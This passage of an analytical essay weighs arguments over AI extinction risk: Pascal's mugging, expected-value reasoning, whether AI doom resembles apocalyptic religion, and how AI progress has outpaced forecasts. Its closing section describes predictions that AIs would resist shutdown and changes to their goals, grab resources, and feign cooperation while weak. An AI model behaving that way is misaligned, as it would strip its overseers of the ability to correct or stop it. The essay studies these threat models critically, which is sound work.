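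A statistical effect called the optimizer's curse is another reason for suspicion. Someone who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is much too high. The effect is worst for speculative projects, whose estimates can be wrong by many powers of ten without anyone noticing.

This is a strong case against anyone who lets the size of the future do all the work. Most proponents deny that they do.

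### "But the probability is high"

Their usual reply is that doom is not improbable. The forum essayist had been asking people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. None of them said one in a sextillion and then appealed to the number of future people. The essayist's own guess was perhaps 1%, which is also an ordinary probability, since about 1% of Americans are in prison or jail at any time.

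Yudkowsky agrees that tiny probabilities are a bad basis for action. He regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging", because people began to use it for any appeal with high stakes, whatever the probability. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, not because the stakes are high. He adds that in a world with several serious threats to human survival, anyone who finds a project with only a tiny chance of helping should be able to find another with a much better chance.

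Some skeptics who call doom arguments "Pascalian" mean that proponents made up their percentages. That is a complaint about the estimates, and it would apply equally to a made-up 50%. For the other skeptics, a philosopher raises a useful question in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, which is whether people who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think we may ignore it even if it is not. If they think it is negligible, they are really disputing the steps of the doom argument.

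One reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* offered a better answer on the skeptics' behalf, saying that the tiny probability they have in mind is that of a future with septillions of people, and that a high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely. Whether this is right depends on what happens after AI. If every century brings a 50% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is about one in a million, and preventing one catastrophe gains humanity little time. If AI is instead a one-time danger followed by a fairly safe period, a high p(doom) makes humanity less likely to reach that period but does not make the period itself any less safe. The reader accepted that a 10% chance of extinction deserves great concern even from people who care nothing about the distant future.

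### Risks of one in a million

Even if the skeptics are right that doom is very unlikely, it may still be worth preventing. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) responds to people who thought the risk was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 and worried that working on it meant falling for Pascal's wager. He points out that people routinely guard against risks as small as one in a million and consider this prudent.

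Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly on their remaining engine, pilots practise for a failure in simulators, and before every flight they plan what to do if one happens during take-off. Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. Any single precaution lowers this risk only slightly, and a pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, yet nobody thinks that taking these precautions means falling for a Pascal's mugging. Similarly, astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilization, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

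Lewis accepts that different rules might apply to a probability like one in 10<sup>60</sup>, and that society may spend too much on some of these precautions. If it does, he says, that is because the benefits multiplied by their probabilities are less than the costs. Skeptics can make the same ordinary objection about value for money in the case of AI.

They have good grounds for making it. A pre-flight briefing takes a few minutes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down a whole field of research. Airlines also know how often engines fail from records of enormous numbers of flights. So Lewis's examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can be large enough to act on, but not that any particular measure against AI is justified.

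### Counting only the living

Proponents can also leave future generations out of the calculation altogether. About 8 billion people are alive today. If a policy lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, from 5% to 4.9% for example, the expected number of lives it saves is

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for about every $3,710 in donations. At that price, saving 8 million lives would cost about $30 billion. A policy that lowered the risk of doom by a tenth of a percentage point for less than that would therefore save lives more cheaply than malaria nets do.

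The comparison can also favor nets over AI safety. Spending $10 billion to lower the risk by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation at $12,500 each, more than three times the price of saving a life with nets. The calculation also has to include any harm the policy does, such as deaths from diseases that a delayed AI would have cured. It covers only doom in which people die, so someone who fears a takeover that leaves everybody alive needs another way to value what people would lose.

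This possibility of losing separates the calculation from a mugging. Bostrom's mugger could answer any doubt by promising more, but nobody can increase the number of living people to make up for a weak argument. Once the chance of success falls below one in 8 billion, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. Proponents who count only the living have to show that the danger is real and that their policy would reduce it.

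### The chance of making a difference

All this arithmetic depends on how much a policy changes the risk. The popular reply that p(doom) is high leaves that amount out, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in April 2026 in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin.

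When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. He is right about the chance of hell, but it is no reason to give him your wallet. What matters is the chance that paying him changes the result:

chance of making a difference = p(doom) if you do nothing − p(doom) if you act

A high p(doom) makes it possible for an action to reduce the risk by a lot, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If doom is 50% likely, an action could in principle remove up to 50 percentage points of risk, but it could also remove none.

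Thornley is right about the logic. He still thinks a person who works on AI safety has a good enough chance of making a difference, because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is less convincing, because equally short chains connect those leaders to millions of people who want something else from them. The length of the chain is therefore weak evidence of how much influence a reader has over them.

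Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a donor has $100,000, and that giving it to an AI safety group has a one-in-ten-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion ÷ 10 million = 800. The same money would buy enough malaria nets to save about 27 children. A donor who wants to maximize the expected number of lives saved should choose AI safety, even though that donation will almost certainly change nothing.

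The donor's chance of one in ten million is ten times smaller than Lewis's threshold of one in a million, but 1,000 times larger than the one in ten billion he calls "reasonably pascalian". It is also about the same as the chance that a single vote will decide an election with 50 million voters, according to estimates Lewis cites. Many people think it reasonable to vote for the public good at those odds.

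The bigger problem for the donor is that the estimate may be unreliable. If the true chance is one in a billion, the donation saves eight lives in expectation and the nets are the better choice. Proponents also disagree about which projects help, and some think others in the field are making doom more likely. If the donation is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one, its expected benefit is zero. An airline can learn from experience that its precautions reduce crashes, but a donor to AI safety has far less evidence that a donation will help.

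### One donor and a whole society

The case looks different when many people act. If 100,000 donors each reduce the risk by one in ten million, and their contributions add up, together they reduce it by one percentage point. A reader of Thornley's post made the same point with a version of Thornley's story in which a huge number of small sacrifices together make heads certain. Each person could refuse because their own sacrifice would probably achieve nothing, but if everyone refuses for that reason, everyone may go to hell.

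| Action | Assumed reduction in the chance that everyone dies | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $100,000 | one in ten million | 800 |
| 100,000 such donors give | one percentage point | 80 million |
| A government adopts a policy | a tenth of a percentage point | 8 million |
| Someone pays Bostrom's mugger to save everyone alive | one in 10 quadrillion | less than a millionth of a life |

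Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds very little to the chance of success. He thinks the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the project as a whole has a tiny chance of success.

For this reason, the reply that p(doom) is high works much better in a debate about public policy than in one about careers or donations. Governments can license the largest AI projects, pay for safety research or forbid some kinds of training. Someone who grants that doom is 10% likely will usually grant that governments could make it noticeably less likely, and the remaining disagreement is about which measures would work and what their drawbacks would be. A person choosing a career also needs to know how much one more worker would add.

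Extreme pessimism could bring the objection back even for governments. If the best treaty anyone could negotiate had one chance in a trillion of preventing doom, spending heavily on the treaty would start to look like paying the mugger. Few proponents are that pessimistic. Even the 99.5% probability of doom that Yudkowsky gave Roose leaves one chance in 200 of escaping, and spending on a treaty that raised that chance by half, to 0.75%, would be nowhere near a Pascal's mugging.

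### Probabilities that really are minute

Some people do end up with tiny probabilities, either because their own contribution is very small or because they insist on counting septillions of future lives. Philosophers disagree about what such people should do, and every answer so far has an unpleasant consequence.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) starts with a person on their deathbed, to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and with each further trade he multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup>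 of working, and dies that night. Kosonen observes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that stopping after ten trades would have given the person a 99% chance of ten billion years.

Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket is better. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as what others call fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.
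- Refuse one of the trades, however many years the devil adds. They call this timidity.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity is harder to defend in a specific case than in general. Suppose that a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person says that no number of lives saved at 9.9% would be better. Beckstead and Thomas change the lottery so that a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time, which is clearly an improvement. They repeat the change, each time multiplying the number saved in the likely case by ten and subtracting one person in the unlikely case. After 1,000 rounds, a win saves an astronomical number of people 99% of the time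 and nobody otherwise, so the overall chance of saving anyone is 9.9%. The timid person has to say that this is no better than the original lottery, even though every step was an improvement.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which will certainly save a life, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson's intuition is to buy the nets, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.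 This also complicates Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice, since people ignored a risk 10,000 times larger than the ones he says we sensibly guard against.

Wilkinson's other arguments are about what people who reject fanaticism have to accept. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how much good there can be. But then the value of saving people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. That depends in turn on how well life went in ancient Egypt or in galaxies we will never reach, so a donor might have to study ancient history before deciding whether to take a gamble.

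Fanaticism has problems too. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that nobody can be completely certain that an action will not produce infinite value. A fanatic should therefore spend their life pursuing tiny differences in that chance, as in Pascal's wager. Kosonen adds that some of the principles behind the arguments for fanaticism contradict one another. One is that distant events that we cannot affect should make no difference to our choices. Another is that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Each seems obvious, but they cannot both be true for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

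The most direct response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714. One of Monton's reasons is that we live only once. Maximizing expected value works for someone who can repeat a gamble often enough for the wins to make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to do that with one-in-a-quadrillion chances. Wilkinson thinks this may be good advice about one's own life but finds it less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their long shots will succeed.

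It is also hard to say which probabilities to ignore, because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. "Ten more happy years" may have a 50% chance, but each exact way of living them has almost no chance, and someone who ignored each of those would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the very best and very worst possibilities, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version, including theirs, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

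Lewis illustrates the same difficulty with the example of crossing a road. He estimates that crossing once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which someone with a slightly higher threshold could ignore. Doing it every day for 70 years brings the risk to nearly one in five. The 100,000 donors face the same problem. If each ignores any probability below one in a million, none of them gives, and together they miss the chance to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Lewis suggests taking a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This would let the donors give, but they would still have to decide which ways are reasonable.

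## The objection that AI doom is an apocalyptic religion

People need an estimate of a risk before they can decide whether it is too small to act on. Skeptics who call AI doom a religion think outsiders should ignore the proponents' estimates because of where the belief comes from.

This objection has three versions, which need different evidence. Scholars of religion focus mostly on ideas, and argue that stories about superintelligence descend from Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. Other critics say that believers in these stories behave like a sect. Barnett and colleagues object to how proponents of AI doom argue, which they consider closer to theology than to science.

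### Descent from older stories

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the best-known case that ideas about AI's future descend from religious ones. Geraci (2010) argued in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others borrow from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. In an earlier article with the same title, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of those traditions: early apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly one to replace it, and expected to live there in purified bodies.

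In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the source of alienation is the human body, which learns slowly and dies. Computers improve exponentially until machine intelligence spreads across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire", and people can join it by copying their minds into machines. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that this story has two stages that match those in Revelation. Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and in the AI version, technology builds a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

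The religious and AI stories are strikingly alike, but fear of death could have inspired each separately. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci admits that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere. His theory is also mainly about the hopes of people like Moravec, who looked forward to the machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building them.

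Other scholars have extended the theory to fears about AI. The anthropologist Beth Singler argued at a 2018 conference that anxiety lies behind both the hopes and the fears. The conference took place in Bedford, England, on a lawn that a religious group called the Panacea Society had believed to be the site of the Garden of Eden. The group expected Jesus to return. Its last member died in 2012, and its money now funds research on apocalyptic movements.

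In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) fits AI doom into a pattern of six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the prophecy is that technology will free people from their frail bodies, but first they lose their jobs and a misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill them. Researchers then solve misalignment, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

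Thelot gets all six stages only by combining the prophecy and utopia that optimists believe in with the danger that pessimists believe in. Thelot also writes that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise in both the Christian story and the AI one, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. The pattern is also very broad. Thelot illustrates the fourth and fifth stages with an approaching asteroid and the scientists who divert it. If asteroid defence fits the pattern, then fitting the pattern can't be a reason for governments to ignore a warning.

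Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, draws a more careful conclusion. In The Immanent Frame in August 2026, she called the phrase "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", meaning that scholars can use it to see where people expect miracles from the future. Her examples are again hopeful. Altman has announced an "intelligence age", and Amodei has written that AI will take humanity where it was already heading, only faster.

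### "A millenarian death cult"

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that he has lived in the Bay Area for over a decade, surrounded by a "millenarian death cult" that warns of a machine god. In his view, it formed as earlier cults did, when anxious people banded together and read the troubles of their time as signs of the end. He thinks the new element is the use of computers, because charts and simulations make a shared fear look objective. He adds that members boast about the forecasts they got right and pass over the rest, and that the forecasts are really the AI companies' plans.

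Recht also borrows an argument from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics and calls such forecasts "technologies of hubris". She argues that once experts turn a political question into a calculation, only people with the right expertise get a say in the decision, even though it affects everyone.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, supports the comparison with more colourful examples. One is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI "Godhead". Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to exist as soon as possible so that it can help more people. It tortures everyone who heard about it and did not help to build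 it, because the threat of torture would motivate people to help. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers.

Neither example is a case of AI doom. Levandowski looked forward to the arrival of his god, and anyone who took the Basilisk seriously would have to build a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky wants to prevent. But the Basilisk supports part of what Recht says, because it shows that people on the forum could frighten one another with an argument that had no evidence.

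In other respects, proponents don't much resemble a sect. They publicly disagree about whether the probability of doom is nearer 1% or 99%. Barnett and colleagues complain that they could find no standard argument or single text that unites the people who worry about AI, although they do see Yudkowsky as a central figure. But a group can mislead its members without a creed. Many people who fear AI doom work together, live near one another and read the same forums, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

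The weakest part of Recht's argument is his comparison with climate activists. He is more sympathetic to them, but writes that they too are sincerely convinced and think anyone who doesn't listen is an idiot. The planet is warming regardless of how the activists behave, so such behaviour is a poor guide to whether a danger is real. Jasanoff's complaint doesn't depend on the comparison with a cult, because experts can shut the public out of a decision even when their forecast is correct.

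### More theology than science

Barnett and colleagues direct the third version at Yudkowsky and Soares, whose arguments they call "theological". They mean that the two build an elaborate theory of perfect, enormously powerful beings that do not exist, and support it with long chains of abstract reasoning. They do not mean that the arguments sound religious or are wrong. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it comes from observations, however badly interpreted. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares rarely define their concepts, and explain them through parables that could mean several things. In their view, the theory leads to a choice between complete success and extinction, with no possibility of muddling through.

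Much of this objection repeats the charge that the theory is untestable. The rest is less serious than it seems, because scientists also reason about things that do not exist. Physics students learn about frictionless surfaces, and Einstein imagined riding alongside a beam of light. This kind of reasoning is harmless if someone later checks the conclusions against the world.

The parables are a problem when they replace an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building superintelligence to raising dragons in captivity. They say it hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once grown they will look at each other, nod and roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody can know this, because dragons don't exist. They are right, and the story also assumes what it should prove, namely that the dragons will be hostile, that they will cooperate with one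 another and that their keepers will learn nothing useful while the dragons are young.

Barnett and colleagues answer the all-or-nothing choice with the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which the AIs can resist control in some situations and people can still correct them. Whether that period will be long enough to learn from is a question about the fourth step of the doom argument. The claim that there is a sharp break between safe and lethal AI may be false, but it is an engineering claim, no more theological than the claim that a dam either holds or bursts.

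### Cohn's five features

Most scholars who compare modern movements with millenarian ones start from the historian Norman Cohn. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) he described the prophets and rebels of medieval Europe, and argued that similar fantasies returned in Nazism and Soviet communism. He explained them partly by psychoanalysis, but according to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, he later decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social movements. His definition has lasted better. Cohn called a movement millenarian if its members expect a salvation with five features:

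- It is collective, so the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is terrestrial, which means that it happens on this Earth and not in heaven.
- It is imminent, and will come "both soon and suddenly".
- It is total, making life perfect and not merely better.
- It is miraculous, because supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

Applying the definition to AI gives different results for doom and for paradise.

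| Feature | AI doom | AI paradise |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Everyone dies or loses control, believers included | Usually for everyone, believers or not |
| Terrestrial | Yes | Yes at first, later in space or inside computers |
| Imminent | Often within a decade or so, but some proponents give no date | Often within a decade or so |
| Total | A total loss | Close to perfection, for some even an end to death |
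| Miraculous | No, though the AI has extraordinary powers | No, though the AI has extraordinary powers |

All five features in Cohn's definition describe a salvation, and AI doom does not offer one. If its proponents are right, they die with everyone else. In a religious apocalypse the world ends because justice is being done, whereas in AI doom a superintelligence kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. If someone replaced "salvation" with "transformation" in the definition, AI doom would be terrestrial, total and often imminent, but a forecast of nuclear war would also have those three features.

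The paradise fits much better. It fails most clearly in that it involves nothing supernatural, but later scholars have dropped that requirement. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) notes that Catherine Wessinger's influential definition includes secular cases, such as groups that expect help from extraterrestrials. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) suggest that AI as a whole can be seen as a millenarian project, because its goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. But AI has been getting closer to that goal, as Alexander pointed out to Pinker.

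Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, warns that scholars use the term in so many ways that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. Skeptics and proponents of AI doom arguments can therefore usually each find a definition that suits their side. The specific differences between these arguments and millenarian beliefs are more informative than whether the label applies.

Some people also believe both that AI could bring paradise and that it could cause extinction. Altman and Amodei have promised a glorious future, and both signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 hoping to build a superintelligence quickly, and only later came to fear one. Barnett and colleagues note that he and Soares still seem to favour making humans more intelligent. Thelot's six stages describe fairly well the beliefs of someone who expects AI to bring either extinction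 or paradise, depending on what a few researchers do in the next few years.

### Prophecies that people can avert

Proponents of AI doom arguments also point out that they want people to prevent the catastrophe, whereas believers usually welcome the Last Judgment or at least accept it. And proponents give the catastrophe a probability, which few preachers do.

Skeptics can answer the first point from the Bible. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city in forty days. They repented, and God spared it. Such warnings are calls to change one's ways, and The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports Singler's view that prophecies of doom have always criticised the behaviour of the living. Skeptics can add that proponents see themselves as an enlightened few in a heedless crowd and believe everything is at stake. The probabilities are a better defence for Hubinger, who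 allows a good chance that nothing terrible will happen, than for Yudkowsky, whose 99.5% is close to a prophet's certainty.

These similarities are real, but true warnings can share them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. They were a tiny minority, the stakes were global, and they wanted the world to change its ways. They were right, and governments later banned the gases. A skeptic will reply that others could check their chemistry, and that is the relevant difference. Finding out whether the doom argument has anything comparable requires examining the argument itself rather than the tone of the warning.

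### When the date passes

If AI doom is a religion, one might expect its believers to keep believing after their predictions fail. The usual source for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand.

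The psychologists joined the group under false pretences, together with several paid observers. They predicted that believers who had given up a great deal and had one another's support would respond to the prophecy's failure by trying to convert more people. The book reports that they did. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned reporters away then began telephoning them. The story became the classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

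Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's private papers, which an archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's chief follower, Charles Laughead, had written to editors about the prophecy. The book says nobody printed his first letter, but Kelly found it in a magazine. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. They treated the hour-plus Martin spent explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December as part of a quiet period, but cited the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of energetic recruiting.

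Worse, the researchers had helped to produce the behaviour they observed. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Martin called him the favourite son of God. On the night of the failure, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, at Riecken's request, gave a speech about refusing to doubt. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light.

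The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and Kelly found no mention of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings. Other researchers have studied Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses after failed predictions, and mostly found less enthusiasm or less recruiting. Kelly also rechecked five groups that a well-known 1985 review had listed as survivors. Two had collapsed at once, one had lost many members, and he couldn't find out what happened to another. He suspects that scholars overestimate how often groups survive because the surviving ones are easier to find.

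The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs after the predicted flood didn't come. He also doubts that a flawed study does much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly accepts that Martin continued to report messages from aliens. Martin gave up her prediction of a flood but still held the belief that had led her to make it.

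A participant in a forum discussion of Kelly's article, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, observed that Festinger's team behaved much as believers do in their theory, vigorously promoting their prediction after it failed. According to the same discussion, Yudkowsky had relied on Festinger's book in an essay about how groups become more extreme.

Skeptics can therefore no longer cite Martin's group as evidence that a failed forecast will make proponents more fervent. Better evidence suggests that a failed date usually weakens a movement. But a person can give up a date and keep the belief behind it, as Martin did. If 2030 passes without the catastrophe in *AI 2027*, it will be worth checking whether people who thought the scenario was likely have lowered their p(doom) or only postponed the date.

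### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, the astronomer who first proposed that the universe began in a hot, dense state, was a Catholic priest. His rival Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance was real, but it had no bearing on the evidence. In 1964, the discovery of radiation left over from the early universe convinced most astronomers that Lemaître was right.

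Scholars who study AI and apocalypse mostly avoid this fallacy. Geraci told AI and Faith that he was describing the religious side of the promises "regardless of the actual likelihood". In the debate that The Korea Daily reported, Singler said she was asking how people talk about the dangers of AI, not whether the dangers exist. The other speaker, the former bishop Stephen Croft, urged politicians not to dismiss the risks because the warnings sound apocalyptic. Thelot does commit the fallacy, concluding that policymakers need not worry much about the latest prophecy because it resembles earlier ones.

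But the origin of a belief can affect whether the fact that people hold it is evidence that it is true. If a thermometer always reads 38 degrees, its reading is no evidence of a fever, though the patient may still have one. Similarly, if people would have come to believe in AI doom whether or not it was coming, their belief is no evidence for it.

Suppose an outsider thinks doom is 10% likely, and then learns that thousands of intelligent people fear it. If such a movement is 60% likely to form when doom is coming and 20% likely when it is not, then by Bayes' theorem the outsider's estimate should rise to 25%. If an appetite for apocalypse makes the movement 60% likely in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall below 10%, because that would require the movement to be less likely to form when the danger is real than when it is not.

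An outsider who raised their estimate from 10% to 25% on the movement's word should go back to 10%. Someone who has checked the arguments has less reason to change their estimate. But few people can check all four steps, so most, including most skeptics, rely on experts for some of them. The bias could also affect those experts. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that religious narratives may distort how people assess the risk from AI without their noticing, and that this is why Toby Ord rates it too highly compared with climate change. If so, proponents may assign too high a probability to each step of the argument, and checking the logic would not reveal the error.

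Skeptics have some good evidence that the belief would have arisen anyway, because people imagined being wiped out by AI decades before electronic computers existed. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with robots killing almost all of humanity.

Hinton and Bengio spent most of their careers building AI without much fear of extinction, although they had grown up with the same apocalyptic stories as everyone else. They began to warn the public after seeing what large language models could do. An appetite for apocalypse doesn't explain why they changed their minds when they did. They had seen AI improve faster than they expected, which supports the first step of the doom argument. But this progress would have impressed them just as much in a world where AI remains easy to control. Showing that proponents' fear responds to the danger itself would require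 finding some who became more or less worried because of evidence about whether people can control AI.

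## What the arguments predicted before any catastrophe, and what happened

People can get early evidence about whether they can control AI only if the doom argument implies something about existing AIs. Proponents say it does, and they point to several intermediate predictions that have come true. An intermediate prediction describes what should happen before any catastrophe if a doom argument is right. Such a success counts for much only if someone made the prediction beforehand and people who reject the argument expected something else.

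### How fast AI improved

The easiest predictions to check are about the first step of the argument, that AI will come to exceed humans at nearly every mental task. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, usually about politics and economics, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd reckons that people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

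| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model can finish 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
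| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, whose figures are in the table, expected faster progress than most people did. Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more than the FrontierMath scores suggest. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of those problems, on the equations that describe flowing fluids, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

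Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Pinker's record is poor too, to judge by the statements Alexander collected in his open letter. By Alexander's account, Pinker had thought since 2019, the time of GPT-2, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. In a 2022 debate with Pinker, Alexander expected larger models to solve some simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models still could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

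The 2022 guess was wrong. The 2023 remark was milder, since AI could have improved a great deal without improving exponentially, but later evidence counts against it too. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, now track AI progress at the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of coding tasks that models can finish was doubling every four to four and a half months.

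This counts against skeptics who thought AI was about to stall, but it does little to support predictions of doom. Many people who expected fast progress also expected it to turn out well, and the company leaders who forecast it most accurately were raising money to build AI.

The formula for the four steps shows how limited the effect is. Someone who gives each step 60% gets a 13% chance of doom. If fast progress persuades them to raise only the first step, to 90%, their chance of doom rises to 19%. Someone who gives the first step 60% and each of the others 10% starts at 0.06%, and would only reach 0.1% even if they became certain of the first step.

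Kraus lists the questions that remain open however capable AI becomes: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before it exists. Fast progress affects the last question because it leaves less time to notice problems and pass laws. It could also help, since more capable models can do more of the research on controlling their successors.

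### Goals that nobody intended

Predictions about AIs' goals are more central to the argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* in 2014, adding that an AI with unfriendly goals might cooperate while it was weak, because people could still switch it off. Both men wrote before anything like today's language models existed, so they could not have fitted the prediction to the results.

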